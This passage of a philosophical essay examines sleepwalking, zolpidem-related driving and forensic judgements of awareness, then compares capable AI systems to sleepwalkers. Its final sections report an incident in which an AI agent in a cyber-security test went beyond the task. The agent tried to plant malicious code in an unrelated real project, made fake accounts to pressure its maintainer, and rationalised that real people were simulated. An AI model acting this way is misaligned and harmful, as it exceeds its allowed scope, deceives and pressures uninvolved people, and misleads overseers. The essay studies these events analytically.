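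Higher doses seem to raise the risk. In the Japanese study, 10 of the 48 patients on the maximum recommended dose had the eating disorder, compared with 4 of the other 109. Older case reports also suggest this, but less clearly. In one collection of 15 zolpidem cases, ten people had taken 10 mg or more, but 10 mg was long the standard dose, so we would expect it to be common among the cases even if dose had no effect.

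### Three explanations of a sleep driver

Suppose the police stop a woman at 1 a.m. after she has taken zolpidem, and in the morning she remembers nothing. She may have been sleepwalking because the drug set off or worsened a disorder of arousal. Schenck (2023), in *Zolpidem-Induced Sleepwalking and SRED*, evidently takes this possibility seriously, since he advises doctors to ask about personal or family history of parasomnia before prescribing the drug. She may instead have been awake, with poor judgement and unable to store memories. Or she may have misused the drug. *Z-drug abuse and dependence*, a Brazilian clinical guideline, defines misuse as any departure from the prescribed use, including taking too much and mixing the drug riskily with alcohol.

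| | Sleepwalking set off by the drug | Awake but not storing memories | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood level | What a prescribed dose would produce | Often what a prescribed dose would produce | Above that range, or alcohol or other sedatives as well |
| Timing | She went to bed and slept first | She had not yet slept, or something woke her while the drug was still active | She took extra tablets, or took them and stayed up |
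| Driving | Practised steering, with trouble when something unexpected happens | Drifting, slow reactions, collisions | The same, and usually worse |
| Response to police | Little or none, unless they wake her | She understands and answers, perhaps with slurred speech | She answers, but may be too confused or unsteady to cooperate |

Unlike the other two explanations, misuse concerns how the driver came to be in her state. A woman who swallows five tablets might then sleepwalk, or might drive while awake and forget it. Misuse matters a great deal for blame. *Hypnotics and driving* reports that a lawyer in Virginia argued that a client who had taken zolpidem was "essentially unconscious" at the wheel, and that the defence failed when it emerged that the client had taken five times the recommended dose. But the dose settles only whether the driver was at fault for getting into that state, not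 whether the driving was intentional.

In 2011, the sleep specialist Mark Pressman compared sleepwalkers with drug-impaired drivers. Sleepwalkers can usually stand and walk without help, but they respond poorly to other people. Many of the drivers who had taken Z-drugs could hardly keep their balance, yet they understood police officers and answered them. Many also had unusually high blood levels of the drug, had not gone to bed after taking it, or had combined it with alcohol or other sedatives. Pressman concluded that drivers like these should not be classed as sleepwalkers.

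### Twenty-nine arrested drivers

Logan and Couper's *Zolpidem and driving impairment* (2001) provides data for checking these predictions. It examines 29 drivers with zolpidem in their blood whom police in Washington State had arrested between 1997 and 1999. The median level was 0.19 mg per litre, which a prescribed dose can produce. Nine of the drivers had also drunk alcohol, and many had taken other drugs.

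Zolpidem was the only drug the laboratory found in five drivers. Other researchers had measured peak concentrations of up to about 0.32 mg per litre after a 20 mg dose, the highest doctors normally prescribed. Four of the five drivers had higher concentrations, at 0.43, 0.47, 0.88 and 1.40 mg per litre, even though police had taken the blood some time after the driving in at least three of them. The fifth, a 17-year-old, had only 0.08. He said he had swallowed two white pills half an hour before police stopped him for weaving between lanes, so he had hardly had time to fall asleep and then sleepwalk.

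The other histories also look more like impaired waking than sleepwalking. One man hit another car half an hour after taking two tablets, and could not stand without support. A woman hit a parked car, some dustbins and a stop sign, drove on, and then fell asleep while the police were examining her. Another woman drifted across the motorway and continued south in the northbound lanes. She was wearing a shirt and underwear, told the officer she was on her way back from the shop, and could not remember her address.

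That last driver is the closest to the popular picture of a sleep driver. What she said gives the drive a purpose, so it comes closest in these cases to answering Anscombe's "Why?", although nobody checked whether she had been to a shop. Her clothes prove little about whether she was asleep, because zolpidem can also make people who are awake less inhibited.

The last of the five, a 44-year-old woman, ran a red light, blacked out and went down an embankment. If she fell asleep at the wheel, the car's descent merely happened to her, as a fall happens to someone who faints on the stairs. She could still have acted intentionally before she reached the lights.

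These cases are limited evidence, partly because police stop people who drive badly, so anyone who drove well in their sleep and got home safely would not be in the sample. Two drivers said they had taken one tablet about 12 hours earlier, yet one had 0.33 mg of zolpidem per litre of blood and the other had less than 0.05. Either the drivers' accounts of what they took are unreliable or people clear the drug at very different speeds. Some antidepressants can slow the breakdown of zolpidem, so a high level does not prove that someone took too much.

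Pressman's contrast in how people respond is not perfectly reliable either. Some of Baldini and colleagues' sleepwalking patients spoke in complex sentences, and a high blood level of zolpidem might make a sleepwalker stagger. The contrast still seems useful for judging which explanation is more likely. Impaired waking drivers are common. *In the Zzz zone* reports that people taking zolpidem or the related drug zopiclone have more than double the usual risk of a collision, and nobody thinks most of these drivers are sleepwalking. In a controlled trial described in *Hypnotics and driving*, people who had just taken 10 or 15 mg of zolpidem performed worse on tests whether or not they had also drunk alcohol.

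### Two drivers with the same gap in memory

Suppose Ruth and Alice each take one zolpidem tablet at eleven. Ruth goes to bed and falls asleep. An hour later, with much of her frontal cortex still producing slow waves, she gets up, drives to an all-night shop in her nightdress, buys ice cream and drives home. Alice never falls asleep. She stays up watching a film, decides she wants ice cream, and makes the same trip, also in her nightdress because the drug has made her care less about how she looks. She forms no memory of any of this. In the morning each woman finds an empty tub in the kitchen and can't explain it.

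Alice drove to the shop intentionally. She wanted ice cream, believed that the shop sold it, and went there for that reason. A passenger who asked where she was going would have got a sensible answer. Her forgetting cannot change this, because everything that made the drive intentional was in place before she forgot it. The same facts can then be turned on Ruth:

1. Alice drove intentionally, although she behaved oddly and remembers nothing.
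2. Ruth behaved in the same way and remembers just as little.
3. Therefore, odd behaviour followed by amnesia does not show that Ruth's drive was unintentional.

It doesn't show that Ruth's drive was intentional either. People who think sleepwalkers perform real actions need some other reason to say that Ruth's own want and belief were guiding her.

Alice's being drugged is not enough reason to reject the first step. She took one tablet, and people who are mildly drunk do many things intentionally that they would not do sober. A high enough dose would give some reason to doubt that step, and it is hard to know what to say about the driver who had forgotten her own address. But to show that Alice did not act, a critic would have to name something she lacked while driving, not just a memory of it the next morning.

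On Levy's theory, an experience has to reach many systems in the brain at once to be conscious. The comparison also weakens the case for treating a sleepwalker's amnesia as a sign that nothing was reaching those systems. Information about Alice's drive reached her systems for planning and speech, but the drug kept it out of long-term memory. Ruth had the same drug in her blood, so her amnesia is very little evidence of what else the information reached. Natural sleepwalkers have taken no drug, but forgetting is normal after NREM sleep too.

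It is easiest to imagine Ruth and Alice behaving alike on a trip where nothing goes wrong. But if the shop is shut, Alice reads the notice on the door and drives to a petrol station that also sells ice cream. If Ruth did the same, she would be finding another way to get what she wanted, and if the middle position is right, we wouldn't expect a sleepwalker to do that. Police records rarely contain anything this informative. Being stopped by the police is also unexpected, but the lights and loud voices could wake a sleeper, so Ruth may have woken up only seconds before the officer questions her.

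## How forensic experts judge whether a person was aware

When someone claims to have attacked another person while sleepwalking, a sleep specialist has to work out, months later, what state the attacker was in. There is usually no recording of the attacker's brain activity, and the victim is often the only witness. Police who stop a driver like Ruth can at least test her blood and write down what she says. Mayer (2024), in *A step further towards scientific arguments for expert witnesses*, complains that experts who testify for the defence have few objective arguments.

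Forensic experts usually judge whether the behaviour was an episode of a known sleep disorder, rather than judging awareness directly. If they think it was, they infer that the person was unaware, because doctors have traditionally described people as unaware during such episodes. But many people report having had experiences during episodes, so an expert could be right that a defendant was sleepwalking and wrong about what he experienced.

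In *Sleep violence*, Mahowald, Bundlie and colleagues (1990) made early recommendations for assessing such cases. They listed the conditions that can lead to violence during the night, including sleepwalking, seizures, REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD) and dissociative states, which have psychological causes. They warned that people may mistake the resulting violence for deliberate assault, suicide or murder. Experts also have to avoid the opposite mistake, since a defendant who was awake has a strong reason to say he was asleep.

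### The usual criteria

AASM's *Parasomnias* (2022), a draft chapter of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's diagnostic manual, sets out how doctors diagnose disorders of arousal. Forensic experts also consider motive and what the person did afterwards. Their main criteria are:

- A history of episodes. People who have sleepwalked before are more likely to do it again, and sleepwalking runs in families. About 22% of children sleepwalk if neither parent did, 47% if one parent did and 61% if both did.
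- Time since falling asleep. Most episodes begin in deep NREM sleep, which comes mainly in the first third of the night.
- Triggers. Lost sleep and stress make episodes more likely, and a noise or a touch can set one off.
- Sudden onset. An incomplete awakening is abrupt, so the violence should not build up gradually, as it might during a quarrel.
- No motive or planning. People who attack someone deliberately usually have a reason, and most experts think that sleepwalkers cannot plan.
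- Confusion on waking. A partly awake brain takes time to recover, so the person may be disoriented for several minutes or longer.
- No attempt to conceal. Someone who hides a knife seems to know that he has done something wrong. He might also hide it in a panic after waking up, so concealment counts for most if it happened during the supposed episode.
- Amnesia. Sleepwalkers often remember little or nothing.

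Experts have not agreed on how to combine these criteria. Popat and Winslade (2015), in *While You Were Sleepwalking*, recommend flexible guidelines because parasomnias vary so much between people and knowledge of them is still limited. Shapiro, Yousef and colleagues (2026), in *Sexsomnia*, propose assessing sexual behaviour during sleep under 19 headings. They stress that no single factor is decisive and that some deserve more weight than others. An umbrella review, also called *Sexsomnia*, gives similar advice and says that researchers still need to validate specific diagnostic markers. Validating them will be hard in criminal cases, because researchers rarely have an independent way to find out who was asleep.

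### The expert evidence about Parks

Five doctors testified for Parks, including Roger Broughton, a specialist in sleep disorders. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, they were sceptical at first but all concluded that he had been sleepwalking. The Crown had its own experts in court to hear this testimony but decided not to call any of them.

Parks met most of the criteria. His relatives had sleep problems, he was under strain, he had no obvious motive, and he was bewildered and drove straight to the police. He had always slept deeply and found it hard to wake up, and according to George Washington University's account of the case, the doctors thought lack of sleep had contributed. He appeared not to notice the cuts on his hands, which fits reports that many sleepwalkers feel little or no pain.

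Experts treat Parks's debts and the theft from his employer as stress that could have triggered an episode, but a prosecutor could treat the same troubles as the beginning of a motive. The tyre iron also suggests planning.

Besides giving a diagnosis, the doctors told the court that a sleepwalker cannot think, reflect or act voluntarily. When asked, one of them said that Parks could not have formed an intention, understood what he was doing or stopped himself. Another, Frank Ervin, said that in deep sleep the cortex is "effectively in coma" and older structures deep in the brain move the body more or less by reflex. Later recordings of episodes contradict this, showing that the motor cortex and several other regions of the cortex partly wake up.

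Broughton and his colleagues were more cautious in their 1994 report on the case, writing that there was "no evidence" that sleepwalkers can form an intention or carry out one they formed while awake. This doesn't show that they can't, because hardly anyone has tested what sleepwalkers can do. The testimony is therefore good evidence that Parks was sleepwalking, but much weaker evidence that he intended nothing.

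We should also be careful about how much weight we give the doctors' agreement, because the defence had called all the experts the jury heard. Experts disagreed in *R. v. Burgess*, an English case in which a man hit a friend on the head with a video recorder after they had both fallen asleep watching a film. He said he did not remember doing it. One expert thought he had been sleepwalking. The prosecution's expert thought that if he had been unconscious of what he was doing, he had most likely been in a dissociative state.

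### What a sleep recording adds

Doctors cannot formally diagnose RBD without an overnight recording, which Popat and Winslade call the most definitive way to diagnose a sleep disorder. But the AASM warns that a normal recording does not rule out a disorder of arousal, because someone who sleepwalks once or twice a year will probably not do it in the laboratory. Keeping people awake beforehand makes an episode more likely. In *Autonomic Modulation During Baseline and Recovery Sleep in Adult Sleepwalkers*, about two thirds of the sleepwalkers had an episode on an ordinary night, and all of them had one after losing a night's sleep. None of the 14 people in the comparison group had one on either occasion. Nobody yet knows how accurate this method would be as a diagnostic test.

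A sleep recording can show how often a person's deep sleep is interrupted, even if no episode occurs during the recording. An interruption is a change lasting at least three seconds, either to faster brain waves or to more muscle activity while the slow waves continue. Lopez, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic criteria for disorders of arousal*, compared adult patients with 50 healthy people. A threshold of 6.8 interruptions an hour correctly identified 79% of the patients (its sensitivity) and 82% of the healthy people (its specificity).

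Counting only the interruptions in which slow waves persisted worked better. A threshold of 2.5 an hour picked out 94% of patients, and none of the healthy people reached six an hour. With only 50 healthy people, though, the study could easily have missed a false-positive rate of a few per cent. Lopez and colleagues classified up to 91.3% of people correctly when they combined the brain recordings with video of people's behaviour.

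Recordings can also suggest a different explanation. According to *Diagnosis and Management of NREM Sleep Parasomnias in Children and Adults*, a major episode that begins outside deep sleep points strongly to a form of epilepsy. In dissociative states, brain activity shows that the person is fully awake before the strange behaviour begins. We would expect the same in someone pretending to sleepwalk.

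A recording can show, at most, that the defendant is prone to episodes. Even a full episode in the laboratory would not show that the defendant was asleep during an attack months earlier. A sleepwalker can attack someone while awake, just as a driver with epilepsy can crash without having a seizure. Perretti, Gales and colleagues (2024) note in *Latency To N3 Interruption In Arousal Disorders* that several experts doubt the value of recordings for this reason.

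Recordings have also made the timing criterion less useful. Perretti and colleagues studied 163 patients and noted when each one first did something like sitting up or looking around during an interruption of deep sleep. This ranged from 25 minutes to more than 280 minutes after the lights went out. Pressman (2023), in *Response to Letter to Editor of Perretti et al*, acknowledges data showing that some patients reach deep sleep within five to ten minutes of falling asleep. Experts can therefore use timing to rule out sleepwalking if an attack happened a few minutes after someone lay down, but for little else. Parks's attack happened at a time consistent with sleepwalking, as most times of night would be.

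### An illustrative calculation

How much a positive recording should change an expert's mind depends on how likely the disorder seemed beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 out of 1,000 defendants who say they were sleepwalking have a disorder of arousal. With a sensitivity of 79%, the test will be positive for 158 of them. With a specificity of 82%, it will also be positive for 144 (18%) of the other 800. Of the 302 defendants who test positive, 158 (52%) have the disorder.

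The table repeats the calculation for other starting estimates, which are also invented.

| Starting estimate that the defendant has the disorder | After a positive recording | After a negative recording |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 52% | 6% |
| 50% | 81% | 20% |
| 80% | 95% | 51% |

How likely a defendant is to have the disorder after a positive sleep recording can range from very unlikely to almost certain, depending on how likely it seemed beforehand. That initial estimate comes largely from the history that the defendant and his family give, and they may have reasons to exaggerate. The recording is therefore only a partial check on their honesty, because what we should conclude from it depends on how much we already believe them.

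The real figures for defendants may also be worse. Lopez and colleagues tested healthy people, but some defendants will have sleep apnoea or other problems that interrupt deep sleep. Perretti and colleagues left out people facing criminal charges, because they might slant their answers to avoid conviction. If false positives were twice as common among defendants as among healthy people, the 52% would fall to 35%.

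Each of these percentages is the chance that the defendant has the disorder. Suppose that chance is 52%, and that if he has the disorder, the other evidence about the night makes it 30% likely that he was sleepwalking during the attack. The overall chance that he was sleepwalking is then about 16%, ignoring the possibility that someone without the disorder had a first and only episode. If the evidence about the night instead made sleepwalking 90% likely if he has the disorder, the overall chance would be about 47%. His behaviour that night can therefore matter more than the recording.

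### Complexity as a sign of awareness

Pressman, who has worked on more than 100 forensic cases, wants experts to concentrate on that night. In *Forensic Evaluation of a Single Episode of a Disorder of Arousal* (2023), he recommends building a detailed chronology from the defendant, the victim, other witnesses and the scene, and then looking for signs of planning, memory or normal social behaviour. His argument runs roughly as follows:

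1. During an episode, the prefrontal cortex is deactivated.
2. People need the prefrontal cortex for planning, memory and other higher mental functions.
3. Therefore, if the person used even one of these functions, he was not in an episode.

His clearest example is Scott Falater, who stabbed his wife 44 times in Arizona. About 20 minutes later Falater went back, found her still alive, dragged her to the swimming pool and held her head under water. His defence was that he had done all this while sleepwalking. But he had hidden the knife and his bloody clothes in his car, and had cleaned and bandaged a cut on his finger. The jury convicted him of murder.

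Pressman is probably right about Falater, but the general rule is too strict. Its first premise implies that the prefrontal cortex is inactive, whereas recordings of episodes show a mixture of slow and fast activity there. The rule also seems to exclude things patients do. Pressman thinks a sleepwalker would not know what a ringing doorbell meant, yet some of Baldini and colleagues' patients packed luggage or rang a neighbour's bell during episodes. The AASM says that people with sleep-related eating disorder may cook entire hot meals.

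Pressman can reply that these are automatic behaviours, which people have practised so often that they no longer need to plan them. But an observer often cannot tell whether behaviour is automatic. In one of his cases, a student with a history of sleepwalking wandered round a dormitory at night and used the lift. Pressman says a sleepwalker could press the buttons at random but could not press one to reach a particular floor. Both would look the same to a witness. An expert would have to know what the student intended before using the lift ride as evidence of whether the student was asleep.

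The rule also creates a problem in the Parks case. Pressman accepts that the drive could have been automatic, since Parks had made it hundreds of times, but he finds the tyre iron harder to explain. He also says that an unprovoked attack on Barbara Woods would be inconsistent with sleepwalking, but that nobody knows whether she provoked Parks by coming to investigate. Denis Woods, however, was asleep when Parks attacked him. In another of his cases, a man stabbed his former partner while she slept, and Pressman counts this as evidence against sleepwalking because she could not have provoked the man. By the same reasoning, the attack on Denis Woods is evidence that Parks was awake.

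Experts would do better to treat signs of planning as cumulative evidence that the person was awake. Hiding a knife, bandaging a cut and returning to drown someone are each much more likely if the person is awake, and together they are strong evidence. Packing a suitcase is much weaker evidence. Shapiro and colleagues advise that no single factor is decisive, which fits this approach, but Pressman explicitly rejects weighing a higher mental function against the other evidence.

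Pressman's rule also creates a problem for using forensic cases to study intentional action. If experts conclude that anyone who seems to have planned must have been awake, then none of the cases they accept as sleepwalking will involve apparent planning. Those cases will appear to confirm that sleepwalkers cannot plan, even if some can.

### Amnesia, pain and alcohol

Amnesia is poor evidence of sleepwalking because so many other defendants claim it. Pressman cites reports that between 10% and 70% of people charged with homicide say they have forgotten some or all of what happened. Some of them are presumably lying, and nobody has adapted the standard tests for feigned memory loss to sleepwalkers. Others may have forgotten because of alcohol or a drug such as zolpidem. A defendant may also piece together a story from what the police and witnesses tell him, and come to believe that he remembers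 it. Some memory of the event is only weak evidence against sleepwalking, since many adult sleepwalkers remember fragments of their episodes.

Insensitivity to pain may be harder to fake at the scene, but it isn't a reliable test either. According to Pressman, 78.7% of sleepwalkers in one study reported feeling no pain during episodes, but about a fifth did not report this. Pain from a fall woke some of Baldini and colleagues' patients. Pressman takes Falater's bandage as proof that he felt the cut, but Falater might have seen that he was bleeding.

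Experts disagree most sharply about alcohol. Defendants often say drinking set off an episode, and Mayer lists alcohol among the frequent triggers of parasomnias. The AASM says recent reviews have found no convincing link, and older reports are unreliable because they depend on people who cannot remember the episode. It advises doctors not to diagnose a disorder of arousal in anyone who was drunk at the time.

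The AASM's main reason is that nobody can reliably tell drunkenness from sleepwalking afterwards. Like Pressman's drugged drivers, drunk people usually stagger but can answer questions, which distinguishes them from sleepwalkers. This contrast does not hold in an alcoholic blackout, when someone may appear to walk, talk and reason normally but remember none of it the next day. The advice is sensible for doctors, but it does not show that drunk people never sleepwalk. If a habitual sleepwalker drinks heavily, goes to bed and attacks someone an hour later, an expert who follows the advice has to leave open whether he was sleepwalking.

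## Comparing capable AI systems to sleepwalkers

Capable AI systems can sound like sleepwalkers. Some work for a long time without anyone directing them. In four incidents that Anthropic, an AI company, reviewed in 2026, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. There is also no settled evidence that such systems experience anything, or that they reliably check what they do against the values their developers tried to give them. When an AI system does something harmful, researchers can often read thousands of words that it produced at the time, whereas an expert who assesses a defendant usually has no record of what the defendant was thinking. Even so, the researchers can be unsure whether the system understood what it was doing.

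Comparing a capable AI system to a sleepwalker implies that the system has no phenomenal consciousness and that it lacks self-monitoring, meaning that it does not keep track of what it is doing and check it against its aims and values. Either claim could be true without the other. Levy, Bayne and the other philosophers who disagree about Parks developed their accounts for human beings, so applying them to a computer program takes some extrapolation.

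### The July 2026 incident

Claude Mythos 5 is a language model made by Anthropic, trained on an enormous amount of writing to produce text. It can act as an agent when other software carries out the commands it writes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well such agents could break into computers. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

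In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's findings, adds that the instructions had mistakenly ruled out the solution the testers intended. The model first tried methods the instructions allowed, and turned to the software project when those failed.

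In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out between steps, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI did not yet know how far the agent had believed they were characters.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tried to find out by restarting the run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long task the software replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Some copies of the model then carried on with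 the task in a simulation without internet access, while others answered questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four additions to the summary, the copies that answered questions said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. The copies that continued the task kept attacking, even with all 16 additions.

### How each view would describe the attack

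On the most restrictive view, Mythos 5 did not act, because only a conscious subject can act and we have no good reason to think that Mythos 5 is one. Bayne's argument could support this view, since he holds that only conscious representations can contribute directly to reasoning about what to do. But Mythos 5 can use whatever it writes in its chain of thought in later reasoning and planning, whether or not it experiences anything. If it experiences nothing, it looks like a counterexample to Bayne's premise. Bayne supports the premise with evidence about human perception, so he could restrict it to creatures like us, but the restricted premise would not show that Mythos 5 did not act.

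The comparison with an anarchic hand, which lifts a cup that the patient knows is too hot, seems more promising. Some copies of Mythos 5 likewise wrote that the attack would hurt someone, while others with the same summary went ahead with it. But the patient fights the hand, and Mythos 5 mostly wrote arguments for what it was doing.

On the middle position, the attack was goal-directed but not intentional. Levy's idea that sleepwalkers follow action scripts fits Mythos 5 badly, because Mythos 5 gave up on one approach and found another. That counts as switching means on the scale of flexibility for sleepwalkers, and nobody has clearly observed a sleepwalker doing it. A defender could say that training supplied an enormous stock of scripts, including some for what to do when a script fails. But scripts that loose explain very little, as with the dinner invitations sent after zolpidem.

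Levy's other main idea fits better. He thinks the facts that made Parks's behaviour wrong never reached the systems that could have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the models they tested mentioned harm to real people in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, so in many runs the issue never came up in the model's reasoning. But when it did come up, the model sometimes explained it away, whereas on Levy's account the thought never occurred to Parks. In one run Mythos 5 noted that it was using a public website and should be careful, then added that "this is presumably staged".

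People who think sleepwalkers perform real actions could say the same of Mythos 5. If Semler is right that beliefs and intentions do not require experience, a lack of experience would not prevent Mythos 5 from acting. By Davidson's test, the attack might be intentional under the obvious description, "trying to complete the exercise". If Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was only a character, it attacked a real person by mistake, as the passenger flew to Ontario by mistake.

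Mythos 5 would have taken a real person to be imaginary, which is the reverse of the mistake made by the man with REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD) who dreams of a burglar. The man's ignorance excuses him, but Mythos 5 has a similar excuse only if it would have stopped on learning that the maintainer was real.

### Whether a false belief explains the attack

Researchers can test this by replaying the run from the same point many times and changing one thing, which is impossible with Parks. If a belief is guiding the behaviour, changing that belief should change the behaviour, as with the patient who was looking for a fox.

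The percentages in the table come from Anthropic's replays, as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the counts out of 25 come from Järviniemi and colleagues.

| Where the replay began | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early, before the attack | Its own earlier reasoning now mentioned possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
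| Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped on its own in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | The transcript now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
| Just before submitting the code | The summary now contained all 16 additions | Carried on in 25 of 25 |
| Just before submitting the code | The same 16 additions, and a section telling it not to attack | Carried on in 3 of 25 |

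A reminder about real people made a large difference before the attack began, but the same kind of information made almost no difference once it was under way. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum". This is the closest resemblance to sleepwalking in either investigation, because Levy's scripts are also hard to stop once they have started. But although Mythos 5's goal was hard to shift, it kept adjusting its methods, and a plain instruction still stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

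The results suggest that belief in a simulation did not keep the attack going, but they do not prove it, because the copies that answered questions were separate from the copies at work. The working copies may have kept treating the maintainer as simulated regardless of what was in the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues checked this by interrupting 25 runs after every turn to ask. The longer Mythos 5 had been working, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. Its answers seem to have followed its conduct, but a belief that explained the conduct should have come first.

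A further complication is that the replays really were simulations, so a model that suspected this would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that this undermines their main findings, because in a related set of tests Mythos 5 stated in fewer than 10% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that a computer clock showing 2026 had to be fictional, although it was 2026. It also argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that would let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training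 rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they did not have enough information about the training to confirm this.

Motivated reasoning is mostly a failing of people who are awake. Here Mythos 5 looks less like Parks than like the people who chose a man as police chief and then sincerely justified the choice by citing whichever qualification he had. Those people were able to reason, but they reasoned badly and did not notice their bias.

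Fischer and Ravizza's account of control helps identify what went wrong. Mythos 5 easily meets their weak requirement for reacting to reasons, since an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. Whether it recognises reasons regularly enough depends on whether answering questions and carrying out a task count as the same process. If they do, Mythos 5 recognised the reason against attacking and failed to act on it. If they don't, the process that carried out the task may hardly have recognised the reason at all.

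The failure is not inevitable in systems of this kind. Järviniemi and colleagues also report tests in 100 invented scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and Opus 5, another Anthropic model, did so in 1%. When Mythos 5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task, so its stated reason for giving up a possible route to its goal was a moral one.

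### Whether models can report their own internal states

Much of this evidence consists of what models write about themselves, and Anthropic has already retracted one conclusion drawn from it. In July 2026 the company said that its models had attacked real targets in three other incidents because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' statements. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when researchers showed them the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the run. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

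Researchers can test self-report better when they already know what state the model is in. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran experiments of this kind in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a particular idea, such as text written in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. When the injection was the right strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected it and named the idea about 20% of the time. It tended to miss weaker injections, and stronger ones confused it. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had written anything about the idea, so it had not inferred this from its own text.

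Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Anscombe's question "Why?". He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he also injected the matching idea into its earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The model's answers evidently depended on its earlier internal state, unlike those of a person who infers their intentions only from observing their own behaviour. But the model was also easy to fool by altering that state.

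Jan Betley and colleagues tested a different kind of self-knowledge in 2025. They trained models on examples of risky choices that were never described as risky, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. A model can therefore learn something about its own tendencies without reading a description of them, though it may not use that knowledge to restrain itself.

Researchers can also look for a model's states directly in its internal activity. In a report published with Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that such analyses indicate that the model, while taking reckless actions, is "aware that these actions are transgressive". "Aware" here means that the model represents this fact, and implies nothing about experience. If the finding also holds for the attack in the AISI test, then Mythos 5 had the information that Levy thinks Parks lacked, but having it did not prevent the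 attack. For the separate incident that Anthropic reviewed in September, however, its analyses gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

Unlike sleepwalkers, models often suspect that they are being tested, but the measured rate depends on the method. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. It may have suspected this all along, or the question may have prompted it to work out the answer, just as a sleeper's report may be a memory or an invention.

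Internal measurements avoid that problem but create others. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding about a later model, Mythos 5.2, that signs of this awareness affected a concrete choice in 43% of the test transcripts Anthropic examined. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

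### Where the comparison fails

Parks woke up, and people could compare the attack with the man they knew. Schopp's account depends on this contrast between the sleeper and his waking values. Mythos 5 has no waking state to serve as the standard. The copies that called the attack harmful were the same model responding to a different request, and we have no more reason to treat its answers to questions as its real values than to treat its conduct that way.

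Sleep is also a temporary condition with physical signs, such as slow waves in the frontal lobes. Nobody has found a part of Mythos 5 that shuts down when it works on a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to difficult tasks. If so, the fault lies in what the model learned and will not pass with time. We excuse Parks partly because his normal abilities were out of action, whereas Mythos 5's abilities seem to have been in use throughout.

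Another large difference is the model's written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 noted what had failed, considered whether the websites it reached were real and revised its plans. Sleepwalkers are not known to do this. Models do not write down everything that influences them, so the reasoning may not show what produced the behaviour. But it was at least partly connected to the attack, because the attack usually did not happen when Anthropic changed what the reasoning said early on.

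Reports of experience are also weaker evidence when they come from a language model. We should usually believe a sleepwalker who describes a falling brick wall, because waking people have experiences and the sleeper has the same kind of brain. A language model has learned from many human descriptions of experience, so it could produce a convincing one whether or not it had experiences. Lindsey's results show that a model can sometimes detect its own states, but this doesn't show that it has experiences, since a thermostat with a fault light can also detect its own states in a very limited way.

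### Experience without self-monitoring, and the reverse

Sleepwalkers often report experiences, so calling an AI system a sleepwalker is a poor way to suggest that it experiences nothing. Sleepwalkers more clearly lack the ability to check their beliefs, such as the belief that a baby is trapped in the bedclothes. Conversely, an AI system could experience nothing and still keep a careful record of its work and stop whenever the work conflicted with its instructions.

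Mythos 5 kept track of what it was doing over a long task better than any sleepwalker is known to have done, but it often failed to check its conduct against the judgement it gave when asked. It therefore did one half of self-monitoring well and the other badly. Calling this "sleepwalking" obscures the difference and implies a claim about experience that neither investigation tested.

Given the evidence, we can call the attack goal-directed and flexible in its means. There is also a reasonable case that Mythos 5 was intentionally trying to complete the exercise, in the weaker sense that its own beliefs and desires guided what it did. This case assumes that a state counts as a belief or desire because of its causes and effects, so anyone who thinks beliefs need a conscious subject will reject it. It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 intentionally attacked a real person, because what it wrote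 about the maintainer changed depending on what it was asked and how long it had been working.

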